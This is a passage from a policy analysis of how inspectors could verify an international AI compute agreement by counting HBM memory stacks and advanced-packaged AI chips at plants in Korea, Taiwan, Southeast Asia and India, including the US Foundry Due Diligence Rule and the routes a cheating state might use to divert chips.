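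A small hidden stock of stacks would be enough for a violation. In the earlier example of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the significant quantity was 55,000 H100-equivalents. A violator able to make chips as good as Rubin would need only about 50,000 HBM4 stacks to reach that quantity, while 1 percent of a year's output, at 11 million stacks a month, is about 1.3 million stacks. Inspectors would therefore need an accurate opening inventory of stacks as well as chips, and would have to search warehouses as well as data centers.

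High-bandwidth memory stacks are so small that theft from a declared plant is a serious problem. Each covers about as much area as a fingernail and is less than a millimeter thick. Without their trays, 50,000 of them would take up about five liters, so one person could carry them in a backpack. Inspectors at a stacking plant would have to search people at the gates and reconcile the testing machines' records with shipments every day. Every working stack has exactly one base die, so an agreement could reduce the risk by having the makers put a serial number on each die.

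### Converting ordinary memory lines

HBM is a minority of DRAM production, even at SK hynix. It took around 30 percent of the company's DRAM capacity in 2025, and TrendForce reports a projection of nearly 40 percent by 2027. In late 2025, SK hynix could make vias in 150,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025). At a 30 percent share, that would leave about 350,000 wafers a month for ordinary memory, all of which could in principle switch to HBM.

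Switching to HBM requires new masks, extra machines to etch and fill the vias, and more grinding, bonding and testing capacity. IFP says a single company, Hanmi, supplies nearly all of SK hynix's bonding machines, and that these machines limit SK hynix's HBM output at least as much as wafer supply does. An inspectorate could track bonding machines as it would EUV machines, and use the count to see how quickly HBM output could grow.

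HBM production also depends on skill. In 2024, TrendForce expected Micron to be able to process only about 20,000 HBM wafers a month, half of what the industry had assumed, mainly because it lacked experience with vias, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. Micron had this difficulty even though it already made advanced DRAM. If it reaches 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, it will have increased its capacity fivefold in under three years, which is a useful guide to how fast an established DRAM maker could expand capacity after a breakout. A newcomer would take longer, and China's CXMT is an intermediate case, since it already makes DRAM.

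Memory makers can also free up space for HBM elsewhere. TrendForce reported that they were repurposing factories that made NAND flash, the memory used for storage. Micron is turning a DRAM fab in Taiwan into a packaging line, according to Borecraft's *Korea’s HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test*.

Manufacturers can convert DRAM production lines to make HBM, but they cannot convert finished DRAM dies, which have no room for the vias and lack the wide connection to the base die. Inspectors could therefore ignore the large stocks of ordinary memory in warehouses and computers.

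Because makers can switch lines between HBM and ordinary memory, they would also find a limit on HBM easier to accept. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as standard DDR5 memory, according to Borecraft, and the shift toward it has left too little ordinary memory for PCs and servers. S&P Global reported in January that analysts expected Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM to rise 116 percent in 2026. If an agreement capped HBM production, the makers could return some lines to ordinary memory, which is in short supply. TSMC would find it harder to replace its AI business with phone chips.

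### Accelerators without HBM

An HBM count would miss some AI chips because they use other kinds of memory. Some of these chips keep data in SRAM, a very fast memory that is part of the logic die. Cerebras, an American company, makes a wafer-sized chip with 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The first chip from Groq, also American, has only 0.23 gigabytes.

SRAM takes up so much silicon that storing a large model in it requires many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes. Eight H200s could hold it in high-bandwidth memory, but holding it in SRAM would take 23 Cerebras wafers or more than 4,300 of Groq's first chips.

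These chips still run finished models very quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, that produces more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras systems can also train models by streaming the parameters from ordinary memory outside the chip, and their owners used them to train the Arabic language model Jais in 2023. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, so such chips may become much more common.

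Other accelerators use GDDR, the memory in graphics cards, or LPDDR, the memory in phones. Both are slower than HBM but cheaper, and connecting them to the chip doesn't require advanced packaging. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of GDDR, in September 2025, and Qualcomm's AI200 card holds 768 gigabytes of LPDDR. Nvidia and Qualcomm designed these products for running models, but a state barred from getting HBM could design a similar chip for training.

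HBM-free accelerators probably supply no more than a few percent of the computing power in AI data centers. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems, which do not use HBM, in stages through 2028. That same month, Epoch AI counted AI chips equivalent to 15 million H100s. Nearly all of them had HBM, and together they already drew about 10 gigawatts.

Gaming cards are the larger gap. Nvidia's RTX 5090 uses GDDR and has between a fifth and two-fifths of an H100's 8-bit speed, depending on how precisely it adds up its results. By that measure, 130,000 to 260,000 cards would match 55,000 H100s. Training on that many cards would be very inefficient, because each has only 32 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with the others slowly. But under a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the significant quantity is only 55 H100-equivalents, or 130 to 260 cards, which a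 small company could buy and install. An HBM count can therefore support a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations but not one at 10<sup>24</sup>.

### Building or hiding a stacking line

Building a new stacking plant takes about as long as planning and equipping it, and governments can shorten the process. The table compares recent stacking projects with new DRAM capacity.

| Project | Type | Start of construction | Next milestone |
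|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Singapore | Stacking | January 2025 | First output early 2027 |
| Samsung, Onyang | Stacking | September 2026 | Operation in June 2028 |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Stacking | April 2026 | Mass production in third quarter of 2029 |
| Micron, Hiroshima | DRAM | By July 2026 | Machines arrive from second half of 2028 |
| SK hynix M17, Cheongju | DRAM | Planned for 2027 | Operation in first half of 2029 |

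Micron's plant in Singapore will have taken about two years to build, based on the dates in *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (Voltgrid News, 2026). Samsung plans to build its Onyang plant in 21 months, a year less than it first intended (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan*). The city of Asan helped by cutting permit time from about ten months to three (정, 2026, *삼성 113조 아산 투자 첫발…온양에 HBM 패키징 5라인*).

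The Indiana plant will take more than three years. It will stack DRAM dies from South Korea and process several hundred thousand wafers a year, according to The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana*. Voltgrid News reports that SK hynix has postponed the start of production by a year.

A new DRAM fab usually takes more than three years from construction to its first shipments, according to TrendForce, so SK hynix's plan for M17 is ambitious. Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026) reports that Micron won't start moving machines into the cleanroom until at least two years after breaking ground. A state that already had DRAM fabs could therefore add stacking about a year sooner than one that had to build both.

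Stacking lines are also easier to hide. Samsung is installing one in an underused liquid crystal display factory in Cheonan, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to expand chip packaging facilities for HBM* (2024). A building like that would look the same from outside after the conversion. The equipment is still expensive, though. Samsung expects to spend 40 trillion won on equipment at Onyang, compared with 6 trillion won on the building, according to 박 (2026), *이재용 "온양, 최첨단 HBM 거점으로"…공장 가동 1년 앞당긴다*.

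A secret line could be far smaller than any of these plants. To make 55,000 H200-type chips a year, a violator would need 330,000 eight-high stacks. At 65 percent yield, that takes about 7,700 wafers, less than 3 percent of the Indiana plant's annual capacity if that capacity is 300,000 wafers. Such a line, like a very small logic fab, would probably escape detection by satellite.

The cheat would still need about 640 wafers a month. Diverting them from a declared fab that officially makes ordinary memory would be easier than building a secret DRAM fab, which would need nearly as many kinds of machines as a secret logic fab. According to TrendForce, Samsung's P3 fab at Pyeongtaek was expected to reach 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and 640 is less than 1 percent of that. Inspectors would therefore have to visit ordinary DRAM fabs too, including those of smaller makers such as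 Nanya and Winbond in Taiwan, but they could limit their monitoring to the masks and the machines capable of making vias.

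## Advanced packaging plants

Inspectors at an advanced packaging plant can tell which chips HBM stacks end up in, because machines there join the stacks to logic dies to make finished AI chips. At a memory plant, inspectors can count the stacks but can't know which chips they will go into.

### How CoWoS joins the pieces

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections and an HBM4 stack has 2,048, far too many for the coarse wiring of an ordinary circuit board. CoWoS solves this by placing the dies on an interposer, a densely wired layer that connects them.

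In the original version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is silicon. A fab uses an older process to print wiring on a wafer and makes vertical connections through the wafer. Machines then attach tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the wafer with thousands of microscopic solder bumps. They fill the gaps with resin, grind the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show, and saw it into modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small board with coarser wiring that connects to the server. TSMC leaves some of this last step to contract packagers, so inspectors may have to follow unfinished modules from one plant to another.

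Other methods differ mainly in what links the dies.

| Method | Company | What links the dies |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | TSMC | A silicon interposer under the whole module |
| CoWoS-L | TSMC | Small silicon bridges set in a resin interposer |
| EMIB | Intel | Small silicon bridges set in the substrate itself |
| I-Cube | Samsung | A silicon interposer or bridges |
| FOCoS | ASE | Thin layers of copper and polymer, with or without bridges |

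EMIB places the dies directly on the substrate, so there is no interposer wafer to count. Designers also change methods. In early 2025, Nvidia was moving from CoWoS-S to CoWoS-L as it replaced its H series with Blackwell, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. An agreement should therefore define an AI chip by what is in the package, not by how the plant assembled it.

### The finished chip as the unit of account

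Once a package is complete, an inspector can read its model number and, if in doubt, run it and measure its speed. US export rules already require similar checks. Since January 2026, companies applying to sell certain AI chips to China have had to certify that the chips perform below set limits (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

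A test measures a chip only as its maker has configured it. Makers sell slower versions of the same silicon, and if firmware sets the speed limit, an owner might later remove that limit. Inspectors should count each chip at the speed its hardware allows.

They could also give each package an entry in a register, with its serial number, its model and the identifiers of the dies and stacks inside. Some of this information already exists. TSMC (2023) says its packaging plant in Zhunan keeps a complete production history for each die. Inspectors could compare the number of dies and stacks in the register with deliveries to the plant, and other inspectors could use the serial number to follow the chip after it left.

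The comparison can be precise because little is lost in packaging. CoWoS yields are above 98 percent, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). At a 98 percent yield, defects could throw off the count by only 2 percent, whereas spare cores alone could throw off a count at a logic fab by a third.

That 2 percent could hide enough working chips to matter. Suppose a plant receives 200,000 logic dies and 800,000 stacks a month, enough for 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and reports 2,000 packages a month as defective. If those packages actually worked, they would add up to about 55,000 H100-equivalents in a year, which is the significant quantity under a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Inspectors would have to see the rejects destroyed, but 2,000 a month is manageable.

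The count should end after the final test, which may take place at another company. King Yuan, a Taiwanese firm that mainly tests chips, is among the companies taking on work that TSMC can't handle, according to CNA's *台積電CoWoS供不應求 封測台廠、英特爾受惠訂單外溢* (2026).

### Plants and capacity

TSMC has seven advanced packaging sites, all in Taiwan. TweakTown's *TSMC is already buying equipment for two CoWoS advanced packaging plants* lists the five older ones, and TSMC has since added Chiayi and a second site in Tainan. The capacity estimates in the table come from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026).

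| Company | Main sites | CoWoS or similar, wafers per month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Hsinchu, Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi, Tainan (two) | 120,000–140,000 |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Kaohsiung and central Taiwan | 50,000–60,000 (all contract packagers) |
| Amkor | Songdo, South Korea | Included in the figure for ASE |
| Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico | – |
| Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea | – |

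Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gives TSMC's target as 125,000 wafers a month, which fits TrendForce's range. In *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, Chen (2026) reports market rumors that TSMC's capacity could reach at least 200,000 in 2027.

These figures are a poor guide to the number of chips because packages are getting bigger. The industry measures package size in reticles. A reticle is the area exposed by a single lithography flash, 26 by 33 millimeters. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 by 2028, with room for about 10 logic dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Wafer ASP Reportedly Nears 7nm* (2026). If the interposers are square, a round wafer holds about 30 of them at two reticles each, 9 at 5.5 reticles and 3 at 14. So 200,000 wafers could yield anywhere from 600,000 to 6 million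 packages, depending on their size. TSMC's planned successor to CoWoS, CoPoS, uses rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges than round wafers. The switch would make wafer figures obsolete, which is another reason to count finished packages.

Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC's packaging has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. No single rival matches it, but the contract packagers together now have around 40 percent as much capacity as TSMC. TrendForce estimates TSMC's share at about 70 percent, compared with the 90 percent in Akimitsu's index. If ASE and Amkor split the rest evenly, the concentration score drops from 8,100 to about 5,350, or from the equivalent of 1.2 equal-sized firms to 1.9. This calculation leaves out Intel and Samsung.

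AI chip packaging is more concentrated than those figures suggest. TSMC gives AI accelerators priority, which pushes orders for ordinary server processors to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). Inspectors at the contract packagers would therefore see many packages that aren't AI chips. They would still have to monitor the production lines for those packages, because the owners could switch them to AI chips.

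TSMC's own plants aren't exclusively for AI either. Zhunan can shift capacity between CoWoS and a simpler method used for phone processors, and one phase at Chiayi is for Apple, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025). Mixed production is less of a problem here than at a fab, because inspectors see the finished chips.

A few customers account for most advanced packaging work. IFP reports that Nvidia has booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's projected output. Inspectors could check a plant's records against Nvidia's orders and deliveries, and an operator hiding production of Nvidia chips would need Nvidia's help or its designs.

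Shortages are spreading advanced packaging work beyond TSMC. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" when asked about competition from Intel's EMIB (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). While the shortage lasts, customers have a reason to try Intel or a contract packager. TrendForce expects it to ease in 2027, but plants under construction in Arizona, and others in Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and India, will still add to the number of sites.

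### A rule that asks packagers to vouch for chips

The US government already relies on packagers to confirm what a chip is. In January 2025, BIS issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, usually known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The rule followed the discovery that TSMC-made dies had reached Huawei despite export controls. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the case showed how Chinese firms could use shell companies and intermediary designers to place orders.

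BIS found that fabs couldn't reliably tell what they were making. A customer could order a die with slightly fewer transistors than the number meant to raise suspicion, then hire a packager to build it into something much more powerful. Contracts could stop a fab from examining the design file, and even a fab that read the file might not be able to work out the chip's performance. BIS therefore chose two things that companies could check: the manufacturing process, which the fab knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the packager can confirm.

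The rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a newer one, is a controlled AI chip for data centers. A fab or packager that wants to export it without meeting the controls has to overcome that presumption in one of three ways:

- The chip's designer is on an approved list, or has interim "authorized" status.
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that it is below the transistor limit.
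- An approved packager does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Companies estimate the number from the area of each die and the density of the process:

$$\text{transistors in package} \approx \sum_{\text{dies}} \text{transistors per mm}^2 \times \text{die area}$$

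At an illustrative density of 140 million transistors per square millimeter, a phone processor of 100 square millimeters has an estimated 14 billion transistors and passes. An H100 die of 814 square millimeters has an estimated 114 billion and fails. (Its actual count is 80 billion, because designers don't fill every part of a die as densely as the process allows.) Eight dies of 100 square millimeters in one package have an estimated 112 billion and also fail, even though each would pass alone. Splitting a chip this way could fool an inspector at a fab, but the packager is well placed to notice it.

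The number of transistors doesn't measure computing power, however, and using it as the test catches many chips that have nothing to do with AI data centers. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. The rule avoids blocking such products by exempting chips from a list of trusted designers. The original list has 33, including Apple and Nvidia. An agreement that had to count Nvidia's chips couldn't use this exemption, and would do better with a test that combines the presence of HBM with measured speed.

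The rule approved 24 packagers, among them TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung. BIS and other agencies vetted them case by case, using open sources and other information available to the government. The rule excludes companies headquartered in China. CSIS reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders packaged at plants in China, even approved packagers' plants. A compute agreement that included China couldn't use a list that the United States alone controlled.

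Fabs have to report to BIS every quarter on chips they make for designers with interim status, giving the designer, the product, the model number if known and the quantity sold. They don't have to report chips made for approved designers. The reports are a useful model for a treaty declaration, but they omit most of the world's AI chips because the approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon.

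The rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls from the same week, but had not formally withdrawn it. Designers with interim status had until April 13, 2026, to apply for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After that date, applicants can keep interim status for 180 days.

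CSIS doubted from the start that BIS had the capacity to enforce the two rules, and the extension suggests that even approving designers takes longer than BIS planned. The rule also depends on packagers' attestations about chips. BIS can punish a packager whose attestation turns out to be false, but no inspector counts the packages leaving the plant. Still, the rule establishes that packagers can obtain the information and that governments can legally require it from companies in several countries.

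### Tools and construction times

A packaging plant needs much less precise equipment than a leading-edge fab. CoWoS doesn't require EUV machines, which cost more than $150 million each, according to TrendForce. It uses older lithography machines, grinders, saws and bonding machines, and many of these have several suppliers. An inspectorate therefore couldn't find hidden packaging plants by tracking one company's machines, the way it could find hidden leading-edge fabs by tracking EUV machines.

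The equipment also arrives sooner. Chen reports that lead times for packaging machines were at least seven to nine months in July, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts them at eight months in October. Both figures date from a severe shortage, so lead times may well fall.

The documented construction times are closer to those of fabs than the difference in equipment would suggest.

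| Project | Type | Start | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Zhunan | Packaging | Construction began 2020 | Opened June 2023 |
| TSMC, Chiayi, phase 2 | Packaging | Work on the site began May 2024 | Planned for 2026 |
| TSMC, Tainan | Packaging, in a former display factory | Bought August 2024 | Small-scale output planned for end of 2025 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Under construction by December 2025 | Planned for 2028 |
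| TSMC Fab 25, Taichung | Leading-edge logic | Planned for end of 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

The Zhunan plant took about three years, roughly as long as TSMC's schedule for Fab 25. The Fab 25 estimate uses a start date from the Taipei Times (2025) and an output date from TVBS. The Chiayi plant should take two to three years, though its first phase fell behind the second because builders found archaeological remains. A state building from scratch would therefore save little construction time by choosing packaging rather than chip fabrication.

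Converting an existing building would save much more time. TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from Innolux, a maker of display panels, and TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) reported plans for small-scale production to begin about 16 months after the purchase. Mastering the process would probably also take less time than the five to seven years that TSMC's chief executive gives for logic chips, since several contract packagers already have a working alternative to CoWoS.

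Packaging capacity can grow very quickly once a company knows how to do the work. TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about nineteenfold. According to press reports in December 2024, it was expected to reach 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Eighteen months later, the estimate for 2026 was a third to a half higher. A state with established packaging plants could expand its capacity quickly after a breakout if it had enough dies and memory.

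### Hiding a packaging plant

Commercial packaging plants are large. The Zhunan site covers 14.3 hectares and the Chiayi site about 20, on the same scale as Samsung's fab in Taylor. Satellites could easily find a plant of this size.

A secret plant could be much smaller. To make 55,000 H200-type chips a year, at about 30 to a wafer, it would need to process only about 1,800 wafers. TSMC says Zhunan can handle more than a million a year. Scaled by output, 1,800 wafers would take up about 260 square meters of Zhunan's site. A real plant would need more room because it would need at least one of each machine, but even ten times that area would fit in an ordinary warehouse. The plant would also use less power and water than a small logic fab.

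Low yield wouldn't prevent the violation either, but if only half the packages worked, the violator would need twice as many dies and stacks.

Monitoring the dies and stacks is therefore the best protection against a secret packaging plant. Its owner would have to steal them, buy them before the agreement began or make them in secret. If inspectors monitored only packaging, a fab could ship unrecorded dies to a hidden plant, and even a complete record of the chips finished at declared packaging plants would not reveal it.

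### Designs that need simpler packages

A designer could also avoid advanced packaging by using GDDR or LPDDR memory instead of HBM. A designer who wants HBM could use smaller packages, each with one logic die and a few stacks, and link more of them over a network. That system would be slower and use more power, but the H100 has a single logic die, and companies have trained many leading models on it.

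HBM may soon stop requiring an interposer. In December 2025, the standards body JEDEC announced that it was close to finishing SPHBM4, a version of HBM4 with a quarter as many data connections, each running faster. Packagers could mount these stacks on an ordinary substrate without silicon bridges or an interposer. If chip designers adopt SPHBM4 widely, hundreds of ordinary packaging plants could make AI chips, and inspectors would have to follow HBM stacks to whichever plants received them.

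## Assembly and packaging in Southeast Asia and India

Intel opened a chip assembly plant in Penang, Malaysia, in 1972, and Southeast Asia has packaged a large share of the world's ordinary chips since. India is now subsidizing similar plants. Most of the plants in both regions package cheap chips for phones, cars and appliances, though press reports often describe all of them as part of the AI boom. The two large projects that matter most to a compute agreement are a Micron plant in Singapore that will stack HBM and an Intel complex in Penang that could join HBM to logic dies.

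### The plants, country by country

Ordinary assembly and test means mounting a die on a metal frame or small board, sealing it and checking that it works. The table lists this separately from advanced packaging and HBM stacking.

| Plant | Work | Investment | Start first planned for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Penang, Malaysia | Advanced packaging | $7 billion over ten years, with other Malaysian projects | 2024 | Building 99% complete |
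| Micron, Singapore | HBM stacking | $7 billion | 2026 | First output due early 2027 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND flash | $24 billion over ten years | Second half of 2028 | Under construction |
| Intel, Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam | Assembly and test | $1.5 billion | – | Running since 2010 |
| Amkor, Bac Ninh, Vietnam | Assembly and test | $1.6 billion planned | Late 2023 | Running since October 2023 |
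| Micron, Sanand, India | Assembly and test of ordinary memory | $2.75 billion | Late 2024 | Running since early 2026 |
| CG Semi, Sanand, India | Assembly and test | $870 million | – | Running since July 2026 |
| Tata, Jagiroad, India | Assembly and test | About $3 billion | Mid-2025 | Pilot production |
| ASIP, Andhra Pradesh, India | Assembly and test | $260 million | – | Under construction |

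In Malaysia, Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion on equipment and automation for its Penang complex over two years from 2027, according to Kwon's (2026) *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. A new assembly plant, PG18, began initial operation in 2026 and will officially open in January. ASE, the largest contract packager, also has several plants in Penang.

Intel's next packaging method, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections to its silicon bridges so that power can reach the chips directly. Intel has validated HBM from three memory makers for a nine-reticle EMIB-T package and will begin volume production in 2027, but Kwon does not say where. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* that Microsoft is the first company to commit publicly to EMIB and plans to use it for its own AI chips. If Intel does any of this packaging in Penang,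 finished AI chips will ship from Malaysia.

*Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) reports that EMIB-T yields had reached 90 percent by August. TSMC's CoWoS yields are above 98 percent, so inspectors at an EMIB-T plant would have to watch more than five times as many rejects being destroyed for the same number of packages.

Micron originally scheduled its HBM plant in Singapore to open in 2026. It moved in the first production machine on November 19, according to *마이크론, HBM4 증설 속 대만 신공장 차질…삼성·SK 추격 변수* (Kwon, 2026), which also cites an estimate that Micron had 18 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter. A labor dispute has effectively halted construction of a Micron plant in Taiwan, which may make the Singapore plant more important to the company.

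If Micron reaches 100,000 HBM wafers a month and stacks a third of them in Singapore, the plant will make nearly a million stacks a month at the yield assumed earlier. At that rate, it would take about a day and a half to make the 50,000 HBM4 stacks that could supply a violation of a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The plant therefore needs permanent inspectors from the day it opens.

Micron's other Singapore project costs more than three times as much but matters much less. Micron (2026) links it to AI demand, but the fab will make NAND flash, which isn't part of an AI chip.

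Vietnam's large chip plants opened to do assembly and testing. Intel's plant in Ho Chi Minh City handles ordinary processors, and Hana Micron, a South Korean company, packages memory in Bac Giang. Amkor's plant in Bac Ninh combines several small chips in one module, mostly for consumer devices. Amkor deserves the closest attention because it already has an alternative to CoWoS in South Korea and could install the same process in Vietnam.

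India had approved 12 semiconductor projects by September 2026, and five were in commercial production (Hindustan Times, *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world*, 2026). CG Semi's plant will package 200 million chips a year at first (Stan, *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat*, 2026). In June, Assam's chief minister promised that Tata's much larger plant in Jagiroad would export about 48 million chips a day from November (IANS, *Assam to Export 48 Million Chips Daily from November*, 2026). But in October he said that pilot production had begun and that the official opening would probably be in December or January (The Sentinel, *PM Modi Likely to Inaugurate Jagiroad Semiconductor Plant in December*, 2026).

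These output figures make an ordinary plant quick to recognize. By the earlier estimate, the world's HBM makers produce enough stacks for about 17 million AI chips a year. Tata plans to package almost three times that many chips every day, so its chips are clearly a different kind of product.

Descriptions of a plant's customers are less reliable. When the Indian government approved the ASIP plant in 2025, it listed phones, set-top boxes and cars as the main uses for the plant's chips. Evertiq's *ASIP breaks ground on $260 million OSAT facility in India* (2026), published a year later, instead lists AI, high-performance computing, data centers and high-speed communications. Both lists could be accurate, since data centers use many small chips for power and networking. But a $260 million plant that packages 96 million chips a year is unlikely to be joining logic dies to HBM.

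The Indian project closest to AI packaging is in Odisha, where the American company 3D Glass Solutions plans to make glass interposers and about 13,200 multi-die modules a year. Even if every module were as fast as Nvidia's B200, a year's output would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, a little over half the significant quantity under a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

### Server assembly

Server factories can't increase the number of AI chips, but they can lose some. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn assembles servers in Johor, Malaysia, and the American company Supermicro also has a factory in the country. In 2024, the Chinese company Lenovo announced that it would make 2,400 GPU servers a year in Puducherry, India.

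If each of Lenovo's servers held eight B200s, a year's production would contain about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Someone would have to steal more than the factory's annual output to commit a violation at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and inspectors would be very unlikely to miss that. Under a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, stealing seven servers with eight H100s each would be enough.

Inspectors could monitor these factories without living there, by comparing the serial numbers of chips delivered with those in the servers shipped and examining a random sample. The records should also cover chips that a factory returns as faulty, because a thief could report a working chip as a return.

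### When AI packaging could reach full scale

Most of the recent projects opened later than planned. Micron's Sanand plant, announced in June 2023, opened about two years and eight months later, more than a year behind schedule. Tata's plant took about as long to go from government approval to pilot production. Both plants do conventional packaging, which is easier than joining logic dies to HBM.

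Intel should be faster in Penang because the building is nearly complete. Machines take about eight months to arrive, so some AI packaging could begin there in late 2027. Full output is more likely in 2029, since the equipment budget runs through 2028. The complex will probably still be modest. Samsung's equipment budget for its HBM plant at Onyang is about eleven times as large, although the two plants do different work.

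A contract packager with a working process could convert part of an existing plant. TSMC planned to start small-scale production 16 months after buying a display factory in Tainan. At that pace, Amkor could begin AI packaging in Vietnam in mid-2028 if it made the decision in early 2027. A company starting from nothing in India in early 2027 would open its plant in late 2029 if it moved as fast as Micron and Tata, and would then need time to raise its yields. Large-scale output in India before the early 2030s seems unlikely.

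Established producers are also slow to open new plants. Voltgrid News compared six AI packaging and substrate plants, and only Micron's has an announced start before 2028. Three are due in 2029. Even so, a five-year agreement signed in 2027 would still be in force when several of these plants reached full output. The agreement would need the consent of Malaysia and Singapore from the beginning, and a way to add Vietnam and India.

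### What the plants would still import

Logic dies and HBM are the most important imports. None of the four countries has a leading-edge logic fab, and Micron makes the DRAM dies for its HBM in Japan and Taiwan. A host state that seized one of these plants could use the dies and HBM stacks on site, but would then run out. Inspectors should therefore track stocks inside the plants as well as shipments.

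AI chips also need large, complex substrates, which come mainly from companies such as Ibiden and Shinko in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. The Austrian company AT&S opened a substrate plant in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2024. But nearly all makers of these substrates use an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

Many of the machines come from abroad as well. Disco of Japan makes grinders and saws, Hanmi of South Korea makes bonding machines, and Advantest of Japan makes testers. Singapore is a partial exception because ASMPT, another maker of bonding machines, has its headquarters there.

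India depends on foreign companies even for ordinary packaging. Enomoto, a Japanese maker of precision components, will bring technical know-how to Tata's Jagiroad plant, according to Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Enomoto sign MoU to boost chip packaging in India* (2026). *Tata Electronics put 16 MoUs on the record at Semicon India* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Tata says it has 16 such preliminary agreements with suppliers and partners, but that its own announcements document only five.

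Experienced staff may be the hardest thing to import in large numbers, although a few senior people can help a lot. Intel recruited Lee Seok-hee, a former chief executive of SK hynix who had led development of two generations of HBM, to run its advanced packaging and assembly operations. Inspectors could treat the hiring of specialists like him as an early sign that a company intends to move a plant into AI packaging.

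### Host states and parent firms

An agreement could cover these plants through their host governments or through the home governments of the companies that own them. Nuclear safeguards use both kinds of authority. INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear material in a state's territory and material under its jurisdiction or control anywhere else.

| | Host state | Parent firm's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Can let inspectors into the plant | Yes | Only with the host's consent |
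| Can order the firm to report output | For plants on its territory | For all the firm's plants |
| Covers locally owned firms | Yes | No |
| Still applies if the firm sells the plant | Yes | Only if the buyer's home state has joined |

Obligations on parent firms would be much quicker to set up. Intel and Micron are American, so a single US law could require them to declare what they make in Penang and Singapore. Amkor is also American, and ASE is Taiwanese. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule already relies in a similar way on companies' attestations about chips packaged abroad.

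China would have good reason to reject this arrangement if nothing else supplemented it. It would have to trust American companies' reports to the American government about plants that Chinese inspectors couldn't enter. If the United States left the agreement, the duty to report could end the same day, but Malaysia and Singapore could still admit inspectors and hold back shipments. This is the strongest reason for a treaty between rivals to include the host states as members.

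Parent-firm obligations also do not cover locally owned companies such as Tata, and they are harder to apply to joint ventures. CG Power, an Indian company, owns about 92 percent of CG Semi, while Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand own the rest. A rule based on majority control would make CG Semi India's responsibility, even though its technology comes partly from its foreign partners.

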